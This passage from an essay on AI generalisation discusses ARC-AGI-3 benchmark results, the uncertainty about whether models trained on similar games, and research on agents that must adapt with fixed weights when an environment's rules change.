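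Goyal and Bengio expected a tight limit on the workspace to improve generalisation, but here the model did worse when it had to pass its knowledge through a small set of notes. However, the better setup also condenses long histories, and the two setups differ in more than how much they carry forward. The comparison suggests that what a model keeps between steps matters a great deal, and that a narrower channel isn't automatically better. It also lends some support to Liao's recommendation to consolidate results at intervals.

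ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's workings as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. This looks like what both Marcus and Bengio asked for, a small set of variables with explicit rules connecting them. Unlike in Marcus's proposal, no engineer supplied the symbols for these games. It is still unclear whether the written rules determined the moves. Researchers could test this as He and Wu tested a workspace, by altering one rule in the notes and checking whether the next moves change to match.

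By December the scores had risen again. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with preserved reasoning. In a separate competition for systems that anyone can run offline, the winner scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The competition's best score on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier test with coloured grids, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% within a year. Faisal credits the progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test.

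New environments may still pose a problem for these models. Developers had known the format since March and could have trained their models on thousands of similar games, though outsiders can't tell whether they did. The models may therefore have been familiar with this kind of game, even though the specific games in the test were new. Even so, a model that works out an unstated goal and then beats most people on efficiency is doing something that Bengio described in 2019 as missing from deep learning.

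### When old experience becomes misleading

Learning the rules of a new game is different from noticing that the rules have changed. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey research on agents that face the second problem with fixed weights. Such an agent chooses its action $a_t$ according to

$$\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,C_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what it observes now and $C_t$ is its context, a limited record of earlier observations, actions and rewards. The weights $\theta$ don't change, so the agent can adapt only through $C_t$. This gives a language model two speeds of learning of the kind Goyal and Bengio wanted. It acquires general knowledge slowly in its weights and keeps temporary knowledge in its context.

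A longer record is usually better while the rules stay the same, but after a change, part of it no longer applies. Suppose a lever paid out 90 times in its first 100 pulls and then broke. After ten failures in a row, the success rate over all 110 pulls is still 82%, although the lever is now useless. Some old evidence is still worth keeping, because an earlier state of the world may return. For example, a driver who comes home from London to a country that drives on the right needs the old rule again.

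Preserving more of a model's reasoning, which worked well in ARC-AGI-3, could therefore backfire when the environment changes. A detailed and correct account of the old rules may make an agent slower to accept new ones. Run and Ding consider the central difficulty to be judging which memories still apply.

Run and Ding argue that the usual tests can't show whether an agent can do this. One common test uses tasks left out of training, but the agent may never experience a change within a task. Another averages the reward over a whole run, so an agent that wins the first 90 of 100 rounds and loses the last ten after the rules change still has a 90% win rate. They instead want researchers to report how quickly an agent recovers after a change and how easily outdated evidence misleads it. They also recommend dynamic regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that always knows the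 best policy for the current rules. The field has no shared standard for reporting these measures, and ARC-AGI-3 scores don't include them.

Such measures would also let researchers test the localised change hypothesis directly on large models. Suppose two buttons in a game swap functions halfway through, while the map, the obstacles and the goal stay the same. An agent that keeps its knowledge in separate pieces should need only a few moves to correct its beliefs about the buttons, and could keep using what it knows about the map. An agent without this separation might keep pressing the wrong button, or start exploring the whole game again. Researchers could distinguish these agents from a record of their moves after the swap, but not from a single score for the game.
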